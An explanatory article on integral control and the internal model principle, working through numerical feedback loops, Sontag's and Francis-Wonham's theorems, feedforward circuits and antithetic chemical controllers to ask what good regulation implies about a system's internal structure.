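# What biological integral control shows about inferring internal models from function

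## What is integral control, and why is it said to contain a model?

Integral control is a method of regulation in which the correction depends on the error added up over time. It is the "I" in PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control, by far the most common kind of control in industry. *PID Control* (Åström and Hägglund, 2020) cites a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 98% of regulatory controllers used PID feedback. Biologists have found integral control, or something that behaves like it, in living things. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (Shoval, Alon and Sontag, 2010) mentions the control of calcium in the blood and the system that steers the bacterium *E. coli* towards food. Control theorists have proved that, under suitable conditions, a system that regulates as well as an integral controller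 does must contain a model of the disturbances it overcomes.

Regulation means holding a quantity near a chosen value, the set point, despite outside influences. An influence that jumps to a new value and stays there is a step disturbance. If the quantity returns fully to its set point while the disturbance persists, the system shows perfect adaptation. In the feeding experiment reported in *Effect of calcium intake and the dietary cation-anion difference during early lactation*, dairy cows on a low-calcium diet kept their blood calcium at the usual level because they absorbed a larger share of the calcium they ate. Here, blood calcium is the regulated quantity and the low-calcium diet is the step disturbance.

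A regulator can respond to a disturbance in two ways. In feedback, it measures the regulated quantity and acts on the error, the gap between the set point and the current value. In feedforward, it measures the disturbance itself and can act before any error appears.

### One loop with numbers

Let a quantity y obey

dy/dt = u + d − y

where u is the controller's action and d is the disturbance. The last term means that y drains away at a rate equal to its own size, as a chemical does when a cell makes it at one rate and breaks it down at another. The set point is 10. At first d is 0, and an action of 10 holds y exactly where it should be. Then d drops to −4 and stays there. If u stayed at 10, y would sink to 6.

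Proportional control responds to the present error:

u = 10 + 9(10 − y)

Now y settles at 9.6. The error is 0.4, so the controller adds 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 to its standing action of 10, and y stops changing because 13.6 − 4 − 9.6 = 0. Nine tenths of the original error is gone, but the last tenth has to remain, because with no error the controller's action would fall back to 10. A higher gain shrinks the remaining error without eliminating it. With a gain of 99 instead of 9, the error is 0.04. Iglesias (2013), in *Systems Biology*, explains that in a simple signalling network, feedback of this kind would need infinite gain to adapt perfectly.

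Engineers noticed the leftover error early. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström describe the first remedy, a bias term called "reset" that people adjusted by hand. In the loop above, raising the standing action from 10 to 14 would bring y back to 10. But if d later changed to −2, y would settle at 10.2 until somebody adjusted the standing action again.

Integral control automates the knob:

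u = z, with dz/dt = k(10 − y)

The variable z is an integrator, meaning that it changes at a rate proportional to its input and stays constant only when that input is zero. Here the input is the error, so z rises while y is below 10 and falls while y is above 10. The positive constant k sets how fast z changes for a given error. With k = 0.25, the system responds to the drop in d as follows.

| Time since the drop | y | z |
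|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 7.06 | 11.06 |
| 5 | 8.36 | 12.85 |
| 10 | 9.73 | 13.84 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 14.00 |

The regulated quantity dips badly, by nearly 3 units, and then recovers completely. The integrator goes from 10 to 14 and stays there.

The recovery stops at exactly 10 because neither variable changes at rest. If dz/dt is zero, then k(10 − y) is zero, and since k is not zero, y must be 10, whatever the size of the disturbance. Setting dy/dt to zero then gives z = 10 − d, which is 14 when d is −4. The resting value of z therefore reflects the disturbance, even though the controller never measured d. It reaches that value by accumulating error. Over the whole episode the shortfall in y adds up to 16, and 0.25 × 16 is the 4 units by which z moved. Åström and Hägglund give the argument in reverse. If the error settled at a value other than zero, its integral would grow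 without limit and the controller's action could never become constant, which contradicts the assumption that everything had settled.

That reasoning shows only where the loop can rest, and a loop may fail to come to rest at all. To check this one, write p for the distance of y from 10 and q for the distance of z from 10 − d. Then dp/dt = q − p and dq/dt = −kp. Solutions grow or decay as e^(λt), where λ² + λ + k = 0, and so

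λ = (−1 ± √(1 − 4k)) / 2

For k above 0 and up to 0.25, the square root is less than 1, so both values of λ are negative. For larger k the root is imaginary and both values have real part −1/2, so y swings around the set point by smaller and smaller amounts. The loop is therefore stable for every k above 0. Shoval and colleagues obtain the same result for the general linear version, with any positive constants. They also point out that delays can undo this stability, because a controller that acts on old readings may set off oscillations.

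The integral loop also keeps its accuracy when the system under control changes. Suppose y begins to drain twice as fast, so that dy/dt = u + d − 2y. Even with no disturbance, the proportional controller now lets y settle at about 9.1. A feedforward controller with the rule u = 10 − d would have held y at exactly 10 in the original loop, but in the altered one y settles at 5. The integral controller still brings y to 10. Perfect adaptation that survives such changes is called robust perfect adaptation, and it is central to much of the theory. A side effect of this robustness is that the disturbance can't be read off z without also knowing the drain rate. For d = −4, the integrator now settles at 24 instead of 14.

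### Where the word "model" comes in

Control theorists specify a class of disturbances by writing down a dynamical system that would produce it. They call this system an exosystem; signal generator is a plainer name. For constant disturbances the generator is

dw/dt = 0, with d = w

If w starts at −4, it stays at −4 forever, and the same holds for any other starting value. The generator can therefore produce any constant, and a step disturbance corresponds to restarting it from a new value.

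Once regulation has succeeded, the error is zero and the integrator's equation becomes dz/dt = 0. This is the generator's equation with a different variable, and that match is the whole basis for calling the integrator a copy of the generator. The integrator shares a law of motion with the outside world, that the disturbance stays constant. The particular value of z comes from the error, which changes z until the error is zero. In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, Sontag offers the intuitive reading that the subsystem generates a "best guess" of the outside signal from how far the output is off. z settles at 10 − d rather than d, which is consistent with his definition because it allows a function to convert one into the other.

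In control theory, an internal model is a subsystem that takes the regulation error as its input and can reproduce every disturbance in the class when that error is zero. The internal model principle is the family of theorems stating that suitable regulation requires an internal model.

The claim that an integrator contains a model has some content, because the integrator copies one generator of disturbances and fails against others. If d falls steadily by 0.1 per unit of time, with k = 0.25, y settles at 9.6, because z can keep rising only while some error remains. If d instead swings up and down by 1 unit, once every 12.6 units of time, the controlled y also swings by a full unit. It would swing by slightly less, 0.9, if u never changed, so the integral controller does worse here than no controller. To cancel a rhythm of known period, the principle requires an oscillator of the same period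 inside the system, and Shoval and colleagues repeat the speculation that circadian clocks evolved to do this for the cycle of day and night. An integrator models constancy at most, and whether such a limited likeness should be called a model is disputed.

The idea predates the theorems, and Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who held that the nervous system models outside events and can therefore predict them. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove this suggestion. They called a regulator optimal when it makes outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. They showed that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping in which each event in the system it regulates determines one action. They allowed that other regulators might do equally well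 without being models in this sense, but said these would be needlessly complicated. They drew the bold corollary that a brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

Conant and Ashby's claim resembles the later one about integrators, but they mainly had in mind a mapping from events to actions. Such a mapping can be as simple as the feedforward rule u = 10 − d, which has no memory or dynamics of its own. They wrote that feedback, or regulation by error, is "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and can only ever succeed in part. In their example, a brain centre that responds to error can raise the temperature of a cow's blood only after it has fallen, whereas nerves in the skin can detect the cold air and trigger heating in advance. The table above supports them in that y falls to about 7 before recovering, but the integral loop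 leaves no error in the final resting value.

The version that applies to integrators came from control engineering. Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, considered linear systems whose regulation must survive small changes in their parameters. They proved that such systems need both feedback from the regulated quantity and a "suitably reduplicated model" of the dynamics of the outside signals. Wonham and Francis (1976) used the name again in the title of *The internal model principle of control theory*. Here "model" means a dynamical subsystem inside the loop, which is much more specific than Conant and Ashby's mapping. Wonham's later note gives the integrator in a PID controller as the familiar example.

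Sontag describes the principle as a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical assumptions. Recent work on Conant and Ashby's theorem is more cautious than their original title. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes the theorem as proven only in limited settings, and *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that one *can* interpret a good regulator as having a model of its environment, not that one must.

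### What an observer could infer

We have had the equations so far, but usually an observer does not. The observer disturbs a cell, or a machine in a sealed box, sees the regulated quantity return to its set point each time, and wants to know what is inside. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, say the internal model principle addresses this question. They note that engineers mostly use the principle to design controllers, while biologists and neuroscientists use it to analyse systems that nobody designed, hoping to rule out some mechanisms and learn what to search for. People who study artificial agents have a similar interest. An Alignment Forum post, *The internal model principle*, explains the mathematics and considers whether it amounts to a selection theorem, a result stating which internal structures are favoured by selection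 for a given behaviour.

"It contains a model" can mean at least three things to such an observer.

The weakest claim is that the system holds information about the disturbance. The numerical loop is enough to show this. If two copies run, one with d = 0 and one with d = −4, y eventually rests at 10 in both. Each controller receives only y, so their inputs are now identical, but one must output 10 and the other 14. Something inside them must therefore differ, and that difference carries the information. The proportional controller avoids this conclusion only because it fails to adapt. Its y rests at 10 in one copy and 9.6 in the other, so the error carries the information. A feedforward controller avoids it by measuring d directly. Inferring a stored record therefore requires assuming that the controller can't measure d, and an outside observer may not be able to justify that assumption.

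A stronger conclusion is that some change of coordinates, a reversible redescription of the system's state in new variables, splits the system's equations into an integrator of the error and everything else. The new variables need not correspond to anything biologists would name. According to *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (2023), the internal model for constant disturbances has to be an integrator, but it may be apparent only after such a redescription. Iglesias gives the example of an incoherent feedforward circuit, in which an input raises the output by one path and lowers it by another. The circuit adapts perfectly without any apparent feedback, yet a change of coordinates turns its equations into integral feedback. In a simple linear circuit of this type, analyzed by Shoval and colleagues, the integrating quantity is the difference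 between two of the circuit's variables, not a substance that could be physically isolated.

The strongest conclusion is that the integrator is a physical part that an experimenter could find, alter or remove. Bin and colleagues describe *E. coli* in these terms. The bacterium adds and removes small chemical tags called methyl groups on its receptors. The level of tagging serves as the memory, and the activity of a signalling enzyme supplies the error. Shoval and colleagues, however, warn that the integrating variable they obtained by redescription may be "merely a mathematical construct with no biological meaning".

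In the numerical loop, all three conclusions are true of z. Anyone who knows the other constants can calculate d from the value of z, the equation for z is that of an integrator, and z could be built as a separate device that can be disconnected. The conclusions coincide because the loop was designed on paper with the integrator as a separate component. We have no such design for a cell, and a theorem that guarantees a decomposition of its equations does not establish which molecules, if any, correspond to the integrating variable.

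## What must be assumed before good regulation implies an internal model?

Good regulation alone implies nothing about what a system contains. Sontag gives the counterexample, a system whose output is zero whatever its input. (Theorists usually measure the output as a distance from the set point, so zero means perfect regulation.) This system rejects every possible disturbance, and no part of it could generate any of them. To build such a system from the loop in the previous section, cut the path by which d reaches y and fix the controller's action at 10:

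dy/dt = 10 − y

Now y rests at 10 whatever d does. A quantity may hold steady simply because nothing disturbs it.

The feedforward rule u = 10 − d leads to the same equation. The controller measures d and cancels it at once, so dy/dt = (10 − d) + d − y = 10 − y. Someone who observes only d and y can't tell perfect cancellation from perfect insulation. A necessity theorem, which derives what a system must contain from what it does, therefore needs an extra assumption that excludes both. Francis and Wonham assume that regulation still works when the regulated system changes. Sontag assumes that the output first reacts to a sudden change in the disturbance and then recovers.

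### Regulation that survives changes in the plant

Francis and Wonham start from a system already divided into a controller and a plant, which is whatever the controller regulates. In the numerical loop, the equation for y describes the plant and the equation for z describes the controller. They require the same controller to keep regulating perfectly when the plant's parameters change. The insulated system fails this test as soon as the disturbance affects y even slightly. If dy/dt = 10 + 0.1d − y, a drop in d to −4 leaves y at 9.6, and nothing in the system corrects it.

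Wonham splits the principle into two assertions: perfect regulation through feedback from the error implies an internal model, and robust perfect regulation implies both the feedback and the model. The loop shows why both are plausible. With d at 0 and y draining at its original rate, an action of 10 holds y at the set point. If y drains twice as fast, the action has to be 20. A controller that measures only d gets the same input in both cases, so it can't output both 10 and 20 and has to use y. But once y has settled at 10, the error is zero in both cases, so the controller must store the difference between the cases, as with the two copies of the loop in the previous section. An integrator can do this for any drain rate.

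This reasoning works only if the parameters vary enough. If the drain rate could never change, the feedforward rule would keep working and nobody could infer an integrator. In his proof for plain sets and functions, Wonham assumes "rich" perturbations, which together move the states of the plant and the signal generator through their whole range.

Accounts differ on how large the changes to the plant must be. Sontag writes that the plant is "arbitrarily perturbed", whereas Francis and Wonham's abstract refers to small perturbations of specified types. According to *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (Bin, Astolfi and Marconi, 2020), robustness usually means that the error still goes to zero after any small enough change in the plant, while the signal generator stays the same. For linear systems, this condition is equivalent to having an internal model. *The Internal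 Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) states that a controller that stabilises the loop regulates robustly if and only if part of it can reproduce the generator's behaviour.

For nonlinear plants, full robustness can be impossible to achieve. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi consider a sine wave of known frequency that passes through some function before it reaches the plant. They prove that no smooth regulator with finitely many variables can bring the error to zero for every small continuous change in that function. A slight distortion of a wave can add any number of overtones, and each overtone would need its own oscillator. A necessity theorem that assumed this much robustness would therefore apply to no smooth regulator with finitely many variables. Constant disturbances avoid this problem because a distorted constant is still a constant. Sepulchre, Cecconi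 and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, point out that an integrator, which models a constant, also needs no calibration, whereas models of other signals must match the real signal's parameters. For example, an oscillator with a period of 12.6 will not fully cancel a rhythm with a period of 13.

A biologist would have trouble checking either of Francis and Wonham's assumptions. In their review of internal models in control and biology, Bin and colleagues doubt that an organism can be meaningfully divided into plant and controller, because it regulates itself. The division matters because regulation only has to withstand changes to the plant. Damage to the controller can impair regulation even in a system built around an integrator. Suppose z in the numerical loop also loses 1% of its value per unit of time, which makes it a leaky integrator. Then y settles at 9.62 when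 d is 0 and at 9.46 when d is −4. If altering a protein made adaptation fail, that would count against robustness only if the protein belonged to the plant.

Sontag's objection to the robustness condition concerns *E. coli*. The bacterium's receptors bind outside molecules, called ligands, and a chain of enzymes carries the signal to the motors that turn its flagella. Robustness to arbitrary changes in the plant would require, among other things, that the bacterium still adapt perfectly after any new direct connection is added from the ligands to the motor signals. Sontag says this "seems difficult to check experimentally". Experimenters would have to build the connections first, whereas they can more easily vary the amount of a protein. Adaptation that survives a change in protein amount is evidence of robustness to that change, but much weaker evidence of robustness to changes nobody has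 tried.

### From input and output to an integrator

Sontag's theorem treats the system as one box, with the disturbance as its input and the regulated quantity as its output, so it doesn't require a division into plant and controller. It assumes signal detection instead of robustness. An earlier version of his note was titled *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, and the later title adds "with Signal Detection".

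For linear systems, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. It uses the Laplace transform, which converts a function of time into a function of a variable s. For a system that starts at rest, differentiation becomes multiplication by s, and integration becomes division by s. The transfer function of a linear system is the transform of its output divided by the transform of its input.

To find the transfer function of the numerical loop, write Y and Z for the distances of y and z from their initial resting values of 10. With the same letters for the transforms, the loop's two equations become

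sY = Z + d − Y

sZ = −kY

and eliminating Z gives

Y = [s / (s² + s + k)] d

For a stable system, setting s = 0 in the transfer function gives the final response to a constant disturbance of size 1. Here that response is 0, which is perfect adaptation. The proportional controller from the previous section has the transfer function 1/(s + 10), which equals 1/10 at s = 0, so a drop of 4 left an error of 0.4.

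Sontag writes a general transfer function as p/q, where p and q are polynomials in s with no common factor and p has the lower degree. His signal-detection assumption here is only that p is not zero everywhere, which excludes the insulated system and the perfect feedforward rule. He then divides q by p, as in long division, to get

q = ap + b

where the remainder b has a lower degree than p. Since Y = (p/q)d, we have (ap + b)Y = pd. Dividing by p and rearranging gives

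Y = (1/a) × (d − (b/p)Y)

This equation describes a feedback loop. One block, 1/a, receives the disturbance minus a correction. The other block, b/p, produces the correction from the output Y alone. Sontag derived this feedback algebraically rather than assuming it.

The remaining step is to show that b/p can generate the disturbances. Suppose they are the solutions of a linear differential equation with characteristic polynomial π(s). For constant disturbances, π(s) = s, and for sine waves of frequency ω, π(s) = s² + ω². Sontag leaves out disturbances that die away by themselves. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) has a similar restriction, requiring the controller to contain the generator's unstable dynamics, the part that does not die away.

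The generator has the transfer function 1/π, and connecting it to the system gives the combined transfer function p/(πq). Each root λ of the denominator, called a pole, contributes a term to the output that varies as e^(λt) and fades only if the real part of λ is negative. The roots of π don't have negative real parts, so the output can go to zero only if p cancels π. Hence p = πp₀ for some polynomial p₀, and the feedback block is b/(πp₀). The numerator b can't cancel π, because any factor shared by b and p would also divide q, and p and q have no common factor. Sontag splits the feedback block into two blocks in series, one of which has π as its denominator. The equations of that block can be written exactly like the generator's, with an added input from Y.

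Now suppose that an observer knows nothing about the inside of the numerical loop, with k = 0.25, and records what happens when d drops by 4. The record follows the curve

y = 10 − 4t e^(−t/2)

which passes through the values in the previous section's table, such as 7.06 at time 2. The transform of the distance from 10 is −4/(s + ½)² and the transform of the drop is −4/s. Dividing one by the other gives the transfer function s/(s² + s + 0.25). So p = s, and long division gives a = s + 1 and b = 0.25:

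Y = [1/(s + 1)] × (d − (0.25/s)Y)

The block 1/(s + 1) is the draining quantity, with a drain rate of 1, and the block 0.25/s is an integrator with k = 0.25. The observer has recovered the integrator and both constants from a single record. The loop failed against the rhythm with a period of 12.6 because π = s² + 0.25 for that rhythm, and p = s does not contain that factor.

A box with different wiring would have produced the same record, however. Consider

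dx/dt = (d − x)/2

dy/dt = 5 + d − x − y/2

Here d acts on y directly and also, with the opposite sign, through x. Nothing runs back from y to x, so this is an incoherent feedforward circuit. Its transfer function is again s/(s² + s + 0.25), and from rest it responds to every disturbance just as the integral loop does. It also contains the integrator implied by the algebra, w = y/2 − x. Substituting the two equations gives dw/dt = 0.25(10 − y). Long division therefore gives a correct description of the box but not of its wiring. Sontag (2025), in *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology*, concludes that a system that adapts perfectly to steps must contain an incoherent feedforward path or a negative feedback loop, and that we can infer little else from its adaptation to steps.

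A robustness test would distinguish these two boxes. If the direct effect of d on y weakens by a tenth, y still returns to 10 after the drop in the integral loop, but it settles at 10.8 in the feedforward circuit. Francis and Wonham's assumption rules out the feedforward circuit. Sontag's 2003 theorem includes it, so the theorem's conclusion must be weak enough to hold for a circuit with no feedback wiring.

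### The nonlinear theorem

Transfer functions exist only for linear systems, and few biological systems are even approximately linear. Sontag's main theorem covers systems of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + d × g(x), with y = h(x)

where x now stands for all the state variables together. The disturbance can enter in a way that depends on the system's state, but only in simple proportion to d. The system adapts if, for every disturbance in the class and every starting state, its variables stay bounded and y returns to the set point.

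Signal detection is now a condition on the relative degree, which is the number of times you must differentiate the output y before the disturbance d appears in the formula. The numerical loop has relative degree 1, because d appears in the equation for dy/dt. If d acted on a precursor of y instead, the relative degree would be 2. Sontag requires the relative degree to be the same in every state and the coefficient of d never to be zero, so that a jump in d always causes a jump in the derivative of y in which d first appears.

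Two technical conditions concern vector fields that Sontag constructs from f, g and h. A vector field assigns a direction and speed of motion to every state. It is complete if a point that follows it never runs off to infinity in a finite time. Two fields commute if following one and then the other leads to the same place in either order. Going a mile north and a mile east commutes on a flat map but not on a globe. These conditions ensure that the new coordinates fit together over the whole range of states. Linear systems meet both automatically, and systems with a relative degree of 1 automatically meet the second because they have only one field. For nonlinear systems, Sontag calls the conditions "quite strong". If the fields are complete but don't commute, the internal model may need the derivatives of y as inputs as well as y. If neither condition holds, he can guarantee the decomposition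 only near a given state.

The last condition is that the signal generator is recurrent, meaning that it repeatedly returns close to its starting point. Generators of constants and regular rhythms meet this condition, but a generator of ramps does not, because ramps rise forever. The theorem therefore does not cover systems that adapt to ramps.

Under these conditions, Sontag proves that some change of coordinates puts the system into the block form

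dv/dt = F(v, z) + d × G(v, z)

dz/dt = H(y, z)

where y depends only on v. The disturbance acts on v but not directly on z, and all that reaches z from the rest of the system is y. In addition, z can reproduce the disturbances. For each one in the class, there is a way for z to evolve while y stays at the set point, such that a fixed function of z equals d at every moment. The numerical loop is already in this form, with v = y and H = k(10 − y).

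The proof shows why the assumptions are needed. Because the generator keeps returning, Sontag can find a motion of the system along which the given disturbance continues and y stays at the set point. Every derivative of y is then zero. One of these derivatives contains d with a nonzero coefficient, so setting that derivative to zero gives an equation that can be solved for d in terms of z. In the numerical loop, this is the relation z = 10 − d from the previous section. In the insulated system, d never appears in the derivatives, so there is no equation to solve for it.

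Sontag illustrates the theorem with a published model of *E. coli* that has two variables, the concentrations of receptors with and without a bound ligand. The output is the difference between the usual and current levels of receptor activity. The relative degree is 1 unless two constants in the model are equal. The sum of the two concentrations changes at a rate equal to the output, so it is the integrator.

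Other systems need a stranger change of coordinates. Bin and colleagues work through a nonlinear feedforward circuit with positive constants α, β, γ and δ:

dx/dt = αd − δx

dy/dt = βd/x − γy

For any constant positive d, y settles at its set point, βδ/(αγ). The integrating quantity is αy − β log x. The two terms containing d cancel in its rate of change, leaving βδ − αγy, which is zero only when y is at its set point. In his 2025 article, Sontag acknowledges that changes of coordinates like this one generally alter the network structure, and that the principle's practical significance for analysing circuit diagrams is therefore "not always clear".

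### What an experimenter could check

The condition on the signal generator is the easiest to meet, since the experimenter chooses the disturbance. Adding a dose of attractant and holding it constant produces a step. But the experimenter can test only some doses, and the theorem assumes adaptation to every disturbance in the class.

Signal detection is also visible, at least roughly, in a record of the output. Sontag considers it a natural assumption in biology. The designer of a car's suspension would prefer that passengers never felt a bump, but an organism often needs to detect a change before returning to normal. An experiment can show that the output moved when the stimulus jumped, but it can't easily show that the relative degree is the same in every state, including states the cell never entered. With noisy measurements, it may be hard even to tell a jump in the output's slope from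 a jump in its curvature.

The inference requires a complete return to the set point, which data can't establish. In Sontag's 2025 article, human T cells were constantly stimulated by an antigen in three experiments, each with eight stimulus strengths. Their output of signalling proteins rose and then fell to near its baseline. An incomplete return changes the algebra. For the leaky version of the numerical loop, the numerator of the transfer function is s + 0.01 instead of s, and long division recovers a leaky integrator as the feedback block. The lasting shift in y after the drop is only 0.15, compared with a temporary dip of nearly 3, so a noisy instrument could miss it. A separate theorem addresses what follows from nearly perfect adaptation.

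Input and output records cannot show whether the disturbance enters in simple proportion, or whether the auxiliary vector fields are complete and commute, so a biologist needs the system's equations to check these conditions. (Theorems specific to chemical reaction networks start from other assumptions.) But with the equations, the biologist can often find the integrator directly. Sontag sees no point in applying the theorem to his *E. coli* example, because the integrator is already explicit in the model.

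Sontag suggests that biologists use the theorem to help choose between mathematical models. If a candidate model meets the technical conditions and contains no integrator, it can't adapt perfectly to step changes in input, so evidence that the cell does so counts against the model. Simulating the model would show the same failure, but only for the parameter values tested, whereas the theorem covers every value for which its conditions hold.

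## How much structure is forced, and where in the system is it?

### Structure grows with the class of disturbances

In the linear proof above, the feedback block had to contain π, the polynomial that describes the class of disturbances. The system must therefore store at least as many values as the degree of π. Each stored value is a variable with its own rate equation, like z in the numerical loop.

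| Disturbances | π(s) | Numbers stored | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | s | 1 | level |
| Ramps | s² | 2 | level and slope |
| Sine waves with a period of 12.6 | s² + 0.25 | 2 | size and timing |
| Constants and those sine waves together | s(s² + 0.25) | 3 | level, size and timing |

A second integrator, v, removes the error that the numerical loop left against a ramp:

u = z

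dz/dt = 0.25(10 − y) + v

dv/dt = 0.05(10 − y)

Once y is back at 10, v stays constant and z rises at the rate v. The loop is stable, so v ends up at 0.1 and z rises exactly as fast as d falls. Sontag's nonlinear theorem does not cover ramps, so only the linear algebra supports this requirement.

A sine wave needs a different pair of variables:

u = 10 + z

dz/dt = v + 0.25(10 − y)

dv/dt = −0.25z

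With no error, z and v oscillate forever with a period of 12.6. Their starting values set the size and timing of the oscillation, and the error adjusts that size and timing until z cancels d. This controller cannot correct a step in d. If d drops to −4 and stays there, y settles at 6, as it would with no controller. To correct steps as well, the controller would need a third stored number.

The minimum structure required does not depend on how complicated the environment is. Araujo and Liotta (2018), in *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size*, mention milk production, changes of diet and bone remodelling as causes of lasting shifts in the flow of calcium into or out of a mammal's blood. If three such influences contributed −2, −1 and −1 to the numerical loop, z would settle at 14, as it does for a single influence of −4. A cow's diet may change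 for complicated economic reasons, but a constant shortfall still requires only one stored number, while a single pendulum pushing on y would require two. The regulated system can also have hundreds of variables without raising the minimum. Extra regulated quantities do raise it, because robust regulation requires a copy of the model for each one, which is why Francis and Wonham called the model "reduplicated".

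Shoval and colleagues mention the speculation that circadian clocks, the roughly 24-hour oscillators in living things, are a biological example of an internal model of a rhythm. They cite no experiment that tests it. The existence of clocks is weak evidence for it, since a daily oscillator has other uses, such as preparing an animal for dawn. The internal model principle predicts more specifically that some quantity should stay at its set point through the daily cycle of light or temperature, whatever the size and timing of that cycle, and that the error in that quantity should adjust the clock. Daylight resets the human clock through the eyes, so that clock receives the disturbance itself, which is closer to feedforward.

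Real clocks also differ from the linear oscillator above in how long they run after the outside rhythm stops. Circadian rhythms continue for many days in constant darkness. In the linear loop, the remaining oscillation in z pushes y off its set point, and the resulting error shrinks the oscillation to about a quarter of its size within one period. An oscillator that responds only weakly to the error could last longer, so this difference doesn't refute the idea, but the linear theorem alone doesn't imply that a clock will keep running.

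### An integrator that is not a part

Counting the stored numbers does not locate them. Consider an incoherent feedforward circuit simpler than the one in the previous section, with y measured as a distance from its set point:

dx/dt = d − x

dy/dt = d − x − y

If d jumps from 0 to 4, y rises to about 1.5 and then returns to 0, while x climbs to 4 and stays there.

Now let z = x − y. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

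dz/dt = (d − x) − (d − x − y) = y

and since x = z + y, the equation for y becomes

dy/dt = d − z − 2y

In these variables the circuit is an ordinary integral feedback loop, in which z accumulates y and a larger z pushes y down. Sontag's *Remarks on Feedforward Circuits, Adaptation, and Pulse Memory* (2008) works through a version in which y drains at any rate a, so that dz/dt = ay and z would never change if y did not drain. The wiring diagram has no arrow from y to an integrator, but there is hidden feedback because y drains by itself and z contains y with a minus sign.

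Suppose next that the link from x to y weakens by a tenth, so that dy/dt = d − 0.9x − y. Now x still settles at d, but y settles at 0.1d, which is 0.4 after the jump to 4. The same z now obeys

dz/dt = 0.9y − 0.1z

so it has become a leaky integrator. No other weighted sum of x and y does better. The sum αx + βy changes at the rate (α + β)d − (α + 0.9β)x − βy. For that rate to depend on y alone, α + β and α + 0.9β must both be zero, which happens only if both weights are zero.

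A loop with z as a separate component would survive similar damage, as the integral loop did in the previous section. In the feedforward circuit, however, weakening one physical link changes both rewritten equations, including the one that made z an integrator. Changes to the equation for z generally shift the resting value of y. Sontag therefore calls it "very misleading" to claim, as people often do, that the integral form is the more robust of the two because y returns to its set point however the equation for y changes.

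The theorem therefore gives a decomposition of the equations, which need not match any division of the circuit into parts. An experimenter could calculate z from measurements of x and y, but could not remove z without changing x or y.

Feedforward circuits aren't always this fragile. In a circuit that biologists call the sniffer, x speeds up the removal of y:

dx/dt = d − x

dy/dt = d − xy

For any constant positive d, x settles at d and y settles at 1. If the effect of x weakens by a tenth, y settles at 1.11 for every positive d. The two effects of the disturbance cancel by division here, so a mismatch in their strengths changes the set point without preventing adaptation. Sontag shows that for small changes around a positive d, the sniffer behaves like the linear circuit above and contains the same kind of integrator. That integrator disappears when d is zero.

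The loss of the integrator at zero is visible in Sontag's simulations, where he applied a disturbance for a while and then cut it to zero. After a pulse of height 1, y settled at about 0.37, and after a pulse of height 2 it settled at about 0.14. An integral feedback loop would have returned to its set point both times, so he suggests using pulses to distinguish the two designs. But recovery does not establish that a system has feedback wiring, because the linear feedforward circuit also recovers fully from a pulse. The pulse also has to end sharply, because the sniffer returned to about 0.9 when Sontag let the disturbance fade gradually.

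### Two species that annihilate each other

Chemistry makes it awkward to build an integrator as a single component. An integrator must be free to move in either direction, but the amount of a chemical can't fall below zero. Briat, Gupta and Khammash (2016), in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks*, proposed a controller that avoids this problem with two chemical species, Z₁ and Z₂. It uses four reactions:

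1. The cell makes Z₁ at a constant rate μ.
2. The regulated species causes the production of Z₂ at the rate θy.
3. One molecule of Z₁ and one of Z₂ meet and annihilate each other, at the rate ηz₁z₂.
4. Z₁ increases the production of the regulated species, directly or through other species.

The amounts of the two controller species therefore obey

dz₁/dt = μ − ηz₁z₂

dz₂/dt = θy − ηz₁z₂

Annihilation removes one molecule of each species, so it can't change the difference between them. Subtracting the equations gives

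d(z₁ − z₂)/dt = μ − θy

The difference is an integrator, and it stays constant only when y equals μ/θ. With μ = 2.5 and θ = 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.25(10 − y), as in the numerical loop. If u = z₁, y returns to 10 after d drops to −4, and z₁ rises from 10 to 14.

Neither species is an integrator by itself, and the disturbance d alone does not determine the stored difference, z₁ − z₂. If annihilation is fast (η = 10), z₂ settles at about 0.02 and the difference is 13.98. If it is slow (η = 0.01), z₂ settles at about 17.9 and the difference is −3.9. The disturbance, the set point and the final z₁ are the same in both cases, so inferring d from the difference would also require knowing η.

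As in the linear feedforward circuit, the integrating quantity is a difference between two species, but here the wiring diagram shows the feedback. The regulated species makes Z₂, Z₂ removes Z₁, and Z₁ makes more of the regulated species. The circuit also still adapts when θ changes. If θ rises by a tenth, the set point moves to 9.1, and y returns to 9.1 after every step. Briat and Khammash (2022), in *Noise in Biomolecular Systems*, list several kinds of molecule that bind each other in the required way, including toxins with their antitoxins and strands of RNA with their complements. Growing cells dilute Z₁ and Z₂, which makes the integrator leaky.

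A single species can do the job if it makes copies of itself. Briat and Khammash describe a controller of the form

dv/dt = αv(10 − y)

Dividing by v shows that the logarithm of v changes at the rate α(10 − y), so the logarithm is the integrator. The logarithm can be negative even though v cannot. This controller can fail permanently when molecules are few, because molecules come in whole numbers and react at random times. If the last molecule of the self-copying species disappears by chance, no more can be made and control ends. The antithetic pair avoids this because the cell makes Z₁ at a constant rate even when none is present.

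Randomness also changes what "perfect adaptation" means. The number of regulated molecules in any one cell keeps fluctuating, whatever the controller does. With the antithetic controller, the average over a large population of cells and the long-run average for one cell both approach μ/θ. This holds if the whole network is ergodic, meaning roughly that its long-run statistics don't depend on where it started.

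### What the reaction-network theorems add

These controllers show what can work, but an observer needs to know what any adapting cell must contain. Theorems about reaction networks assume that the system consists of chemical species and the reactions among them, which lets us conclude more about where the integrator is.

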